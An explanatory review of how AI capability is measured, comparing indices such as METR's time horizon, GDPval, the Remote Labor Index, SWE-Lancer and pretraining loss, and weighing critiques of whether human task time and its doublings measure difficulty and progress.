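The best-known simple average is Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines a model's benchmark scores into one figure out of 100. The version introduced in January 2026 covered ten tests in four equally weighted groups: agent tasks, coding, scientific reasoning and general abilities. The company runs the tests itself under the same conditions for every model, which avoids one weakness of the ECI, whose scores come from mixed sources. Anyone can also see how a model got its score, because the index doesn't rely on a statistical model.

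An average treats a point on an easy test like a point on a hard one. A model that scores 90 and 10 on two tests gets the same average as one that scores 50 on both, even if the second test is far harder. The company also has to replace saturated tests. The January version lowered the best models' scores from about 73 to about 50, though the models had not changed. The ECI, unlike a plain average, can link old and new tests through models scored on both.

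### Blind comparison with professionals

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, compares the quality of models' work with that of professionals. It covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy, including law, nursing, engineering and finance. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work and produced the finished documents, spreadsheets or designs. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. Other experts from the same occupation then compare the model's version with the professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie.

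At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 48 percent of comparisons. GPT-5.2 reached 71 percent in December 2025, and GPT-5.4 reached 83 percent in March 2026. The comparisons cover much more of the economy than METR's suite, and they measure quality that no automatic scoring program could judge. However, the judging is not very consistent, as pairs of human experts agreed only about 71 percent of the time.

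GDPval provides little evidence of how much an agent can do on its own. Each task comes with complete instructions and the necessary files, and the model delivers one answer without having to handle requirements that emerge partway through the work. Its scores also saturate quickly, since a model that beats professionals nearly every time has almost no room to score higher.

### Paid projects and money earned

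The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests agents on whole freelance projects. Its 240 projects include product design, animation, architecture, video and data analysis. Freelancers had already done them for pay, taking a mean of 29 hours and a median of 11.5. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The index is the percentage of projects that pass.

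In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5 percent of the freelance projects, and GPT-5 passed 1.7 percent. METR's success curve for GPT-5, drawn through its 50 and 80 percent time horizons, predicts a success rate of about 21 percent on an 11.5-hour task. The two figures for GPT-5 are compatible because METR's curve describes mostly software tasks with clear instructions, while most of the freelance projects involve images, sound or other media. But the gap shows that a time horizon is of little use to someone who wants to hire an agent for that kind of work. The 2025 results are too old to describe current agents.

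A pass rate gives no credit for partial work, so an agent that completes nine tenths of every project scores zero, the same as one that cannot open the files. When pass rates are low, with nearly all agents scoring between 1 and 3 percent, the index can barely separate them.

SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI published in February 2025, scores agents by money earned instead of projects completed. It contains 1,488 freelance software jobs with a combined price of $1 million, and an agent earns a job's price by passing its tests or choosing the same proposal as the real manager did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned about $400,000. Prices ranged from $50 to $32,000, so the most expensive job counts as much as 640 of the cheapest, and a few results can change the total substantially. Price is also a poor guide to how hard a job is for models, since their success on SWE-Lancer did not depend on it. Test earnings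 would overstate real income too, because copies of the same agent would soon push down the price of the jobs it could do.

AI companies' revenue is a measure that doesn't rely on artificial tests. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. Todd thinks customers probably get more value than they pay for, because competition from open models keeps prices low. But revenue also reflects sales efforts, prices and how quickly businesses adopt new tools. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's 10 times, so growth in the total would have sped up as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company had grown faster.

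### Speed-up of human workers

The most direct way to measure how much AI helps people work is an experiment. In the first half of 2025, METR had experienced open-source developers work on real tasks in their own projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI tools for each task. METR (2025) found that tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the developers believed that AI had made them faster. This is strong evidence against relying on people's impressions. However, the experiment tested early-2025 tools with developers who knew their code very well, so it provides little evidence about AI's effect today.

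By the time METR started a second trial in late 2025, AI had become useful enough to affect which tasks developers submitted. METR (2026) quotes a developer who avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, because METR might assign them to be done without AI. Among developers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The true saving was probably larger, because the trial was missing the tasks on which AI saves the most time.

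Without a good experiment, researchers must infer the speed-up from indirect evidence. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to this figure. All of them imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's total output if the code is as good and as concise as before, though Kwa notes that others at METR disagree.

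How much extra code increases research output depends on how important coding is to the research. Suppose output is the product of code and other work, each raised to a power that reflects its importance, with the powers adding up to 1. If the power for code is one half, eight times the code and the same amount of other work give √8, or about 2.8, times the output. If it is one third, they give twice the output. The real gain is smaller if the new code is longer than it needs to be.

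Surveys are a cheaper measure, and in May 2026 METR (2026) published one that asks separately how much AI increases people's speed and how much it increases the value of what they produce. The two can differ because people use AI for extra work they would not otherwise have thought worth doing. METR regards surveys as useful but flawed, because people find complicated questions about quantities hard to answer. In informal polls at Anthropic, some staff put the company's speed-up as high as 12 times, but METR gave these answers little weight.

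A speed-up cannot replace a capability score because it depends on who is using the AI, what they are doing and how long they have been learning to use it. It can also rise when people get better at using the same model. METR's time horizon is a steadier measure for comparing one model with the next.

### Pretraining loss

Most language models first learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly they do this. To calculate it, researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average these values over a large body of text. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about seven (e^1.94) equally likely tokens.

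Loss falls very smoothly as models get larger and see more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published this fit for their own models:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens should have a loss of about 1.94. Making both numbers about 3.2 times as large takes ten times the computation but lowers the loss only to 1.86. The 1.69 in the formula is the lowest possible loss, because text itself is not fully predictable.

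This regularity lets developers detect small improvements long before a model can complete any task, without human workers or an answer key. For the November 2026 assessment, Anthropic gave METR access to various pretraining measurements, according to a METR passage that Mowshowitz quotes.

But nobody can tell from a drop of 0.08 in loss whether a model can debug a program. Loss describes the model before it gets a scaffold or the further training that turns it into a useful agent, so two agents built on the same model can have very different time horizons. Losses are also comparable only if both models were tested on the same text and neither was trained on it, with an adjustment if they divide the text into tokens differently.

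### Which measure suits which question

The ECI is the best of these measures for judging whether overall progress has sped up, because it covers many kinds of test and a long period. A time horizon is more useful for explaining to a non-specialist what an agent can do in software. Someone choosing between current models will learn more from Artificial Analysis's index, or better still from its individual test scores.

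GDPval suits an employer who wants to know whether a model's draft would be as good as a professional's, and the Remote Labor Index suits one who wants to hand over a whole project. SWE-Lancer measures what share of a market in small software jobs an agent could take at existing prices. A speed-up trial is the right way to measure how much faster a particular team works with AI, if people will still agree to work without it. Pretraining loss is mainly useful to developers who want to know whether a new training method is an improvement.

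| Measure | Unit | Human data needed | Ceiling | Old and new models comparable? | Closeness to economic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Human working time | Measured or estimated task lengths | None, but needs long tasks | Yes, on one suite | Medium, mostly software |
| ECI | Index points | None | None, but needs hard benchmarks | Yes | Low |
| Artificial Analysis's index | Points out of 100 | None | 100 | Only within one version | Low to medium |
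| GDPval | Share of wins and ties | Professionals' work and judgments | 100% | Yes, on the same tasks | High for single documents |
| Remote Labor Index | Share of projects accepted | Freelancers' work and judgments | 100% | Yes, but weak agents all score near zero | High |
| SWE-Lancer | Dollars | Market prices | $1 million | Yes | High for small software jobs |
| Speed-up trials | Change in working time | People working with and without AI | None | Only with a new trial | Very high for the people tested |
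| Pretraining loss | Average negative log probability per token | None | A floor set by the text | Yes, on the same text | Very low |

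## Whether human time measures difficulty for an agent

On its page about the measure, METR describes a time horizon as "a measure of the difficulty of a task". Human time is the only information about difficulty in its formula. Some critics think time is the wrong kind of quantity for measuring difficulty, and others think METR measured human time badly.

### Whether difficulty is a matter of time at all

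In the LessWrong post *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, Adam Scholl (2025) doubts that hours can put tasks that demand physical effort, computation, scientific insight or skill with people on one scale of difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to work out information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail through the Northwest Passage, but Scholl sees no sense in which Amundsen's voyage was three fifths as hard as Shannon's work.

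Scholl also suggests that a good measure of agency should help describe how humans differ from one another, since they are the only capable agents we have known for long. But it is hard to see how a longer time horizon would explain why Isaac Newton or James Watt achieved so much more than their contemporaries.

One commenter replied by imagining aliens with far larger working memories than ours. Working memory explains much of the difference in ability between people, but it might explain almost none of the difference between these aliens, because something else would limit them. Likewise, task length could limit AI agents even if it doesn't explain why some people are more able than others. This seems right, since people of ordinary talent finish projects that last for weeks, whereas the agents of 2025 failed at most tasks that take a person a day.

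Another commenter compared METR's results to scaling laws, the regular way in which a model's prediction errors shrink as developers use more computation. Those laws are useful even though nobody derived them from first principles. METR's claim is also statistical. It depends on agents failing clearly more often, on average, on software tasks that take people longer, which could be true even if nobody can compare the difficulty of a voyage with that of a theory.

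Scholl accepts that a measure can be useful without capturing anything deep, but thinks the case for this one is weak, partly because METR's tasks have precise instructions and automatic checks, so somebody already knew what a solution would look like. Scholl expects such problems to be easier than those where nobody knows this, and AI to be unusually good at them because developers can train models on the same kind of check. This is a reason to doubt that a time horizon carries over to scientific discovery, but human time may still separate easy tasks from hard ones within METR's set.

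On those tasks the relation is strong overall (R² of about 0.8 in METR's original study), although Nguyen and Fithian found almost no relation among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes. Tasks can also be long for different reasons. David Rein described a task on AXRP in which the agent must find two inputs that produce the same output from an altered version of MD5, an old algorithm for fingerprinting data. Someone who knows the published attacks on MD5 has a large advantage, and Rein thought the task depended more on expertise than on a long series of actions.

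### Whether METR timed the right people

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the scale is unsound even for software, and objects that the tasks are unrealistic. They involve no other agents, a single mistake is rarely penalized, and the environment seldom changes except through the agent's actions. METR lists these differences itself, and Witkin adds that no model in the original study completed more than 30 percent of the messier half of the tasks. This objection mainly concerns whether the results apply to real jobs.

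Witkin argues that the recorded human times are too long. METR recruited 140 engineers for HCAST, mostly through its employees' professional contacts, and Witkin estimates that each task had about three successful attempts. METR paid the engineers $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, so someone who took longer on a task earned more for it. Witkin also cites METR's finding that outside contractors took far longer than METR's own maintainers to fix problems in its code.

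Baseliners had less incentive to work slowly than the argument about pay suggests. The bonus for being the fastest was the hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on the task. On a four-hour task, the bonus was worth four hours' pay, so wasting an hour raised a baseliner's expected pay only if it reduced their chance of winning by less than 25 percentage points. If METR had another task available, a baseliner who finished early could also earn the same hourly rate on that task, with a chance of another bonus.

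The comparison with maintainers is better evidence that the times are longer than experts would need. Human time would still predict success just as well if experts were faster by the same factor on every task, but Witkin replies that the factor probably varies. An expert can't save much time on a one-minute task but might finish an eight-hour task in one hour.

Suppose the error grows steadily from nothing on the shortest tasks to a factor of eight on the longest. The lengths of METR's original tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings, and this error would remove three of them. A doubling time of seven months would become about nine. In a note for METR, Kwa makes the general point that errors related to length have a limited effect on the trend when the range of lengths is so wide. The tasks would also stay in the same order of difficulty.

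Witkin expects the confidence intervals would be enormous if they included uncertainty about the human times. In ErnestScribbler's re-analysis, including random uncertainty in those times widened the intervals only slightly, though an error in the same direction on every task could matter much more.

Witkin also checked whether models might have seen the answers. Witkin could identify 35 HCAST task families in the original suite, of which 11 had public solutions and another 10 consisted of public tasks. If a model has memorised a solution, the time a person needs does not measure how hard the task is for that model. Memorised answers would usually weaken the relation between human time and success, but they could make it look stronger if the shorter tasks were more likely to be public.

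These criticisms are good reasons to distrust the exact number of hours, but they do not support Witkin's conclusion that the benchmark tells us almost nothing. One reader suggested turning the criticisms into predictions that another research group could test, such as how much faster a sample of people paid differently would finish the tasks.

### The same method in other fields

In July 2025 Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng of METR tried the method on nine existing benchmarks. They ran almost no new experiments. They looked for benchmarks with public scores for many models and some guide to how long people take, and added a term for lucky guesses to METR's formula:

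p = c + (1 − c) × σ(β(log h − log t))

Here c is the chance of guessing correctly. It is 1/4 for a question with four options and 1/1,000 for a question on the AIME, a mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

They could estimate the slope, β, when a benchmark had separate scores for individual tasks or for easy, medium and hard tasks. They left a benchmark out of their main analysis if more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25 per doubling of human time. At a slope of 0.25, a task twice as long has 1.28 times the odds of failure. On METR's own suite, the average slope is about 0.6, so a task twice as long has about 1.8 times the odds of failure.

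| Kind of task | Guide to human time | Does success fall as it grows? |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench) | Kwa's rule of thumb for easy, medium and hard problems | Yes, more steeply than on METR's suite |
| Contest mathematics (Mock AIME) | Estimates based on the length of the exam | Yes |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Times reported by two experts | Clearly for a weaker model, hardly for a stronger one |
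| Visual computer use (OSWorld) | Length of recorded demonstrations | Unknown, so they assumed a slope of 0.6 |
| Questions about videos (Video-MME) | Length of the video | Barely |

The mathematics, science and programming benchmarks all gave the best models time horizons of between 50 and somewhat over 200 minutes, with doubling times of two to six months, so METR's software result was not an isolated one. But some of the human times were very rough. For one set of mathematics problems, Kwa did 28 of them, got 24 right, and used those times. For the AIME, Kwa divided the exam's three hours among its 15 questions, assuming that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest.

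On LiveCodeBench, human time predicts failure very well, but it may be standing in for something else, such as the need for a clever idea. Kwa's rule of thumb gives 8 minutes for an easy problem and 40 for a hard one, a factor of five. For the success rate to fall only as steeply with human time as it does in METR's suite, that factor would have to be about 40. Kwa and Cheng suspect that the hard problems are also harder in ways that do not make them take longer.

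On GPQA Diamond, questions that took experts longer were harder for GPT-4 Turbo, but expert time made little difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions correctly. A few faulty questions might explain the Gemini result, since even a perfect model would get them wrong however long they took experts. Kwa and Cheng proposed checking for such faults but had not done so.

#### Computer use and physical tasks

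Time horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, though they were growing about as fast as the others. OSWorld's developers examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than three quarters of them. People rarely have trouble clicking on a button, so the time they need for a task is a poor predictor of this problem. Similarly, in a note for METR, Kwa gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

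The short horizon on OSWorld depends on the assumed slope, because only overall scores were available. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a newer and harder set of computer tasks, provides a better test. Annotators recorded how long each task would take a skilled user, and the researchers called a task hard for agents if the average score of five models, including partial credit, was below 0.3.

| Time for a skilled user | Share of tasks that are hard for agents |
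|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% |
| Over 2 hours | 76.3% |

Longer computer tasks are clearly harder for agents on average, but nearly half of the shortest ones are hard too. The researchers attribute the difficulty of these short tasks to the demands of seeing the screen and interacting with it.

How hard a task is for AI depends a lot on the kind of task, even among tasks that take people about the same time. A serious game of chess or Go takes people a few hours, but AI overtook the best human players at chess in 1997 and at Go only in 2016.

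#### Questions about videos

Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7 percent of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4 percent of questions about videos lasting between 30 minutes and an hour. Kwa and Cheng extended that trend and calculated that its success rate would fall below 50 percent only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. They did not treat this as a time horizon of 17 hours, because the success rate fell too slowly as videos got longer.

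Most of a long video may be irrelevant to the question, so the researchers also tried a benchmark that marks the parts a viewer needs. They ran GPT-4o mini on its 3,000 questions. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by an estimated 0.9 percentage points, but the confidence interval included zero.

Kwa and Cheng explain the result by saying that a question about a long video need not take more steps to answer than one about a short video. But the result is weak evidence about human time, because people can skip ahead, which makes a video's length a poor guide even to how long they take. Kwa and Cheng could not find human times for these questions.

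### Price and success on freelance jobs

On SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's set of priced freelance software jobs, o1 did not do significantly worse on the expensive jobs. This surprised Kwa and Cheng, because the jobs resemble the tasks in HCAST and SWE-bench Verified, where human time predicts success.

The type of job made more difference. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a survey of benchmarks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 26.2 percent of the jobs that required writing code and 44.9 percent of those that required choosing the best of several proposals.

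OpenAI's result may mean that hours are a poor guide to what is hard for a model, or that prices are a poor guide to hours. A client usually sets a price before knowing how long the work will take, and may pay extra for an urgent repair. Distinguishing the two explanations would require human times for the jobs. The result does rule out using price as a substitute for timing people, and Kwa and Cheng advise against calculating a time horizon in dollars.

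### Thousands of tasks from ordinary jobs

The largest challenge to human time as a measure of difficulty comes from a study of tasks outside software. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. They kept the tasks on which GPT-4 predicted that a language model would save at least 10 percent of the time. They then used GPT-5 to write examples of each task, each about 150 words long and containing all the necessary information.

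The answers came from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 and were limited to 700 words each. Workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated five answers to the same example on a scale from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. The workers also estimated how long the example would take a person. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without changes.

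The data contain 60,845 ratings of answers to 6,648 different tasks. Overall, 60 percent of the answers were good enough to use as they were. Success fell with human time, but very slowly:

p = σ(1.02 − 0.27 log₁₀ t)

Here t is the human time in minutes. The table compares this curve with METR's curve for an agent with a two-hour time horizon and a slope of 0.6 per doubling.

| Human time | Tasks from ordinary jobs | METR's curve |
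|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 70% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 65% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 23% |
| 40 hours | 53% | 7% |

A slope of 0.27 per tenfold increase in human time is equivalent to 0.08 per doubling, a third of the level at which Kwa and Cheng would drop a benchmark. The steepest slope of any job family, for personal care and service, was only 0.12 per doubling. In about half of the 22 families, including legal work and healthcare support, the slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The slope for computer and mathematical jobs was among the steeper ones at 0.09, but it was far shallower than the slope for METR's software tasks, so subject matter alone does not explain the difference.

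Mertens and colleagues tested several other explanations. They fitted their curve to METR's data and got a slope of 1.08 per tenfold increase in human time, four times as steep as their own. (METR's usual slope for a single agent is about 2. Combining models of very different ability may have flattened the curve.) Leaving out METR's shortest tasks lowered the slope only from 1.08 to 0.99. Fitting a separate curve to each model in their own data did not make the curves much steeper.

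Errors in the workers' time estimates would also flatten the curve. But the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to turn a slope of 1.08 into 0.27. Alexander Barry's figures for METR's researchers imply that their estimates are typically wrong by a factor of about two. Workers judging a short description may be less accurate, but such errors are unlikely to explain most of the difference between the two slopes.

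The design of the survey is a more likely cause. Much of a week's work is finding information, trying things and fixing what goes wrong. Little of that work remains if the description already contains the information and the result is a page or two of text. A reader can also approve a plan that would fail in practice, whereas METR's scoring programs check whether the code works. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their examples leave out work with files, software and other people. Screening out tasks that GPT-4 rated as having little use for AI probably also removed many failures.

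The survey is good evidence that human time is a poor predictor of whether a model can write an acceptable document, but it is weaker evidence about whether an agent could do a week-long job.

#### What people ask Claude to do

Records of actual use fall in between. Anthropic analysed two million samples of Claude's work from one week in November 2025. Among requests that companies sent through its programming interface, the success rate fell from about 60 percent on tasks of less than an hour to about 45 percent on tasks of five hours or more. The trend crossed 50 percent at 3.5 hours. In ordinary conversations with Claude, the success rate fell more slowly and would reach 50 percent at about 19 hours.

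Anthropic suggests that people in a conversation break a long task into steps and correct Claude along the way. That would remove much of what makes long tasks hard for an agent working alone. But Claude estimated the human times and whether it had succeeded. Users also choose what to ask for, and if they avoid long tasks they expect Claude to fail, the curve will look flatter than it would on a fixed set of tasks.

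### What a time horizon means when the curve is flat

Human time predicts failure best when a longer task contains more steps that must all succeed, and when the test catches a mistake in any of them. Software and contest mathematics are mostly like this. Mertens and colleagues show that METR's formula can follow from such a chain of steps, with a steeper slope if the number of dependent steps grows faster with task length. Human time predicts failure poorly when failures come from something that even short tasks require, such as accurate clicking, or when the extra length adds no steps for the agent.

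A formula will still produce a time horizon in those cases. The next table shows how its meaning changes with the slope.

| Slope per doubling | Success on a task 16 times as long as the time horizon | How many times longer the 50% time horizon is than the 80% one | Effect of raising success from 50% to 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (METR's suite) | 8% | 5 | Time horizon grows 1.3 times |
| 0.25 (Kwa and Cheng's limit) | 27% | 47 | Time horizon grows 1.7 times |
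| 0.08 (tasks from ordinary jobs) | 42% | Over 100,000 | Time horizon grows more than 5 times |

The time horizon marks a fairly clear change from tasks the agent usually completes to tasks it usually fails when the slope is 0.6, but not when the slope is 0.08. The curve from the survey of workers reaches 50 percent success at about 100 hours and 80 percent at less than three seconds. An employer who saw only the 100-hour figure would not expect the models to fail more than a third of one-hour tasks. Slightly stricter raters would have reduced that figure to 20 hours.

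Growth rates are misleading for the same reason. In the survey, the task length at which the best models reached a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which sounds much faster than METR's seven months. But the failure rate took 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve. With the same yearly improvement in success and a curve as steep as METR's, the doubling time would have been about 17 months. Mertens and colleagues prefer to report the change in the success rate.

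Even when the slope is steep, other factors can affect difficulty. *Tracking Difficulty with Feature Portfolios* (2026), a post by researchers at Fulcrum, examines whether human time is "sufficient", meaning that it explains nearly everything that makes a task hard. If human time were sufficient, METR could choose any two-hour tasks and get the same result. But if vague instructions make a two-hour task harder, the time horizon depends on how many vague tasks are in the suite.

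The post proposes recording several features of each task, including the combined cost of the human and AI labour needed to complete it. People can use AI while researchers measure this cost, as they now do at work, which is a practical advantage. But the cost changes whenever AI gets cheaper or better, so researchers would have to measure it again every few quarters. A list of features would be harder to understand than a number of hours, and nobody has shown that it predicts agents' success better across many fields.

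For now, anyone who publishes a time horizon for a new kind of work should also publish the slope. Where longer tasks are hardly any harder for agents, Kwa and Cheng think a plain percentage score may be more informative.

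## Whether each doubling is the same amount of progress

Even on software tasks, where human time helps predict failure, it is unclear how much better an agent has become when its time horizon doubles. METR's chart gives every doubling the same height, so going from 4 minutes to 8 looks like as much progress as going from 4 hours to 8.

### Scales that rank and scales that measure

Some scales only put things in order. A league table shows that one football team has done better than another, but the gap between first and second place may be much larger than the gap between second and third.

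Equal steps on a thermometer are equal increases in temperature, so going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because the Celsius scale sets zero at the freezing point of water. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so 400 kelvin is twice as hot as 200.

Hours also have a true zero, so an eight-hour task is twice as long as a four-hour one. But an agent with an eight-hour time horizon is not necessarily twice as capable as one with a four-hour horizon, and each doubling is not necessarily an equal gain in capability. The number of words someone knows in a foreign language is also an exact count, but learning 1,000 more words improves a beginner's French far more than a fluent speaker's.

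METR's formula makes doublings equal in one narrow sense. If the slope stays at 0.6 per doubling, each doubling of an agent's time horizon multiplies its odds of success on every task in the suite by 1.8. This holds only if difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, but Nguyen and Fithian found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Even equal gains in the odds of passing METR's tasks might not be equal gains in what people mean by capability.

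### How scores become hours

Gregory Lewis, one of the critics Nguyen and Fithian cite, argued in August 2026 that much of the chart's shape comes from converting test scores into hours. He compared each agent's time horizon with its raw score, the percentage of METR's tasks it completed. The time horizon grew roughly exponentially with the score, doubling about every six percentage points.

The comments under *How to game the METR plot* give an example with three models from 2025. The last column shows what the six-point rule would predict.

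| Model | Score on the suite | Time horizon, relative to o3 | Predicted from the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 66% | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 70% | about 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | about 3 | 2.8 |

Given the same test results, someone who saw only the scores might think AI had improved slightly in 2025, while someone who saw only the time horizons would think it had become three times as good.

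The match is close for two reasons. First, as in the Rasch model, an agent's result depends almost entirely on how many tasks it passes. Second, METR chose tasks whose lengths are spread over many doublings. One second to 30 hours is nearly 17 doublings, so if the tasks were spread evenly, each doubling would contain about 6 percent of them. Doubling an agent's time horizon would then raise the share of tasks it passes by about six percentage points.

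Lewis applies the same conversion to people. If Alice completes 70 percent of METR's tasks and Bob completes 50 percent, Alice's time horizon would be about ten times as long as Bob's, but few employers would conclude that she is ten times as good an engineer.

### If capability were proportional to hours

On Time Horizon 1.1, Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes. The difference of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire time horizon. If capability were proportional to time horizon, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a greater advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

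Lewis finds this absurd, though he grants that Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend and that its confidence interval is very wide. When the horizon is measured at 80 percent success, the same step is only about 40 percent as large as all earlier progress. But the problem is not limited to Opus 4.6, since the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 also added more hours than Opus 4.1 had in total.

When any quantity more than doubles, it grows by more than its previous value. If a new chip has more than twice as many transistors as the old one, it has added more transistors than the old one had. That doesn't seem absurd, because it is only a claim about the number of transistors. The time-horizon example is a good argument against treating hours as proportional to capability, but it leaves open whether each doubling is an equal step.

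Lewis suggests that each doubling of the time horizon might be the same amount of progress, because the time a person needs for a task may grow exponentially with how hard the task is for them. An adult who knows the multiplication tables answers a question from them much faster than a child who has to work it out. The same adult might need weeks with textbooks to solve an exam problem that a doctoral student in mathematics could solve far sooner. Psychologists who study how long people take to answer test questions often use models of this kind, in which a more able person is faster by a constant factor.

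If Lewis is right about this, the logarithm of human time is the natural scale of difficulty. Each doubling would then be about the same amount of progress, and AI would have been improving at a steady rate rather than exponentially. This would also explain why the Epoch Capabilities Index rises in nearly a straight line over the same period. But Lewis doesn't claim to have found the true scale. He thinks existing measures can show which of two models is more capable, but not how much more.

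### Fourteen tasks and a straight line

The first of two complaints in *How to game the METR plot*, a 2025 LessWrong post, is that the year's most important results depended on only 14 tasks, those between one and four hours long in the original suite.

METR had also published a description of every HCAST task. Most of those in this range were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises, so a developer that wanted a longer time horizon could train its model on similar problems. The author does not accuse anyone of doing this deliberately. Developers had commercial reasons to work on the same skills, and that work could lengthen a model's time horizon without making it much better at other tasks.

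This is a good reason not to read much into a small lead by one model, but it matters less for the long-run trend. By Lewis's six-point rule, passing one more of the original 170 tasks would lengthen a time horizon by roughly 7 percent, while the trend covers about 13 doublings. METR has also used a larger suite since early 2026, so the count of 14 no longer applies.

The second complaint is that METR's method produces the exponential trend almost automatically. To test this, the author used only each model's overall accuracy and the lengths of the tasks, ignoring which tasks the model had passed. Assuming the same slope of 0.7 for every model, the author calculated the time horizon that would give each model its overall accuracy. The results again formed a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Under this calculation, two models with equal accuracy would get the same time horizon even if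 one passed only the short tasks and the other only the long ones.

The experiment shows that overall accuracy contains nearly all the information in a time horizon. It doesn't show that the trend is automatic, because the accuracies came from real models released on particular dates. If developers had made no progress for a year, accuracy and the time horizon would both have stayed the same. One commenter pointed out that a model that solves one more task continues the trend only if it is released at the right time.

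The author also suspected that METR's logistic curve was responsible, and several readers tried alternatives:

- A METR employee replaced the logistic curve with a straight line against the logarithm of task length. Some of the fits were very bad, but the trend was still exponential.
- Another reader estimated success at each task length from tasks of similar length, without assuming any overall shape. The confidence intervals were wider, and the trend was similar.
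- A third removed the very short SWAA tasks and checked how average success falls with task length. It fell by 7.6 percentage points per doubling, compared with 7.2 for the full suite, although human time now explained only about half of the variation between tasks, down from 83 percent.

The author replied that the choice of a logistic curve probably did not matter. METR's later comparison of curves supports this. Even for Claude Opus 4.6, the model most sensitive to the choice, the differences between reasonable curves amount to only about four months of progress if time horizons double every seven months.

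### Whether the conversion is a free choice

METR could not freely choose how scores convert to hours, because the times come from people doing the tasks. It did choose how to space the tasks, but the spacing affects scores much more than time horizons. Suppose one suite has ten tasks that take people 1, 2, 4 minutes and so on up to 512, and another has ten that take 50, 100, 150 minutes and so on up to 500. An agent that can do every task up to 100 minutes long and none beyond that would score 70% on the first suite and 20% on the second, but its estimated time horizon would be between 64 and 128 minutes on the first and between 100 and 150 on the second.

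| Longest task the agent can do | Tasks passed when lengths double | Tasks passed when lengths are evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|
| 64 minutes | 7 | 1 |
| 128 minutes | 8 | 2 |
| 256 minutes | 9 | 5 |
| 512 minutes | 10 | 10 |

Each time the agent's limit doubles, its score rises by a steady amount on the first suite and roughly doubles on the second. The steady rise in scores on METR's suite therefore partly results from how METR spaced its tasks, and the raw score is not a more neutral measure of progress than the time horizon. Kwa and colleagues reweighted their tasks to imitate other distributions of length and found that their results hardly changed.

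This answers the charge that the exponential trend comes from METR's choice of tasks, but not Lewis's point about people. If human time grows exponentially with difficulty, steady progress will look exponential when measured with any accurate set of human times. A METR researcher replying under *How to game the METR plot* thought this relation was natural. Buying groceries, for example, consists of driving to the shop, shopping and driving home. If each level of complexity combines several tasks from the level below, human time multiplies at every level.

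The same researcher saw no reason why an agent with twice the time horizon should feel twice as good to use, and guessed that it might speed up work by a factor of only 1.2 on tasks much longer than its time horizon. The researcher still thought AI had improved dramatically, because models had gone from failing to nearly saturating a series of successively harder mathematics tests.

#### Value in hours

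Someone estimating an agent's economic value may care about hours directly, whatever the true scale of capability is. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so completing a 16-hour task saves twice as much in wages as completing an eight-hour one. Lewis accepts this as a reasonable defence of the scale, but doubts that time horizons and economic value are closely connected in practice.

The value of a doubling also depends on the user's work. Suppose an agent's time horizon grows from 8 hours to 16, and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles. Its predicted success rate rises from 92 to 95 percent on 30-minute tasks and from 35 to 50 percent on 16-hour tasks. Someone with long projects gains far more from this doubling, unless failures on the short tasks do serious harm.

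#### An alternative growth curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used METR's own figures but reached a different conclusion about growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, after which growth should have slowed.

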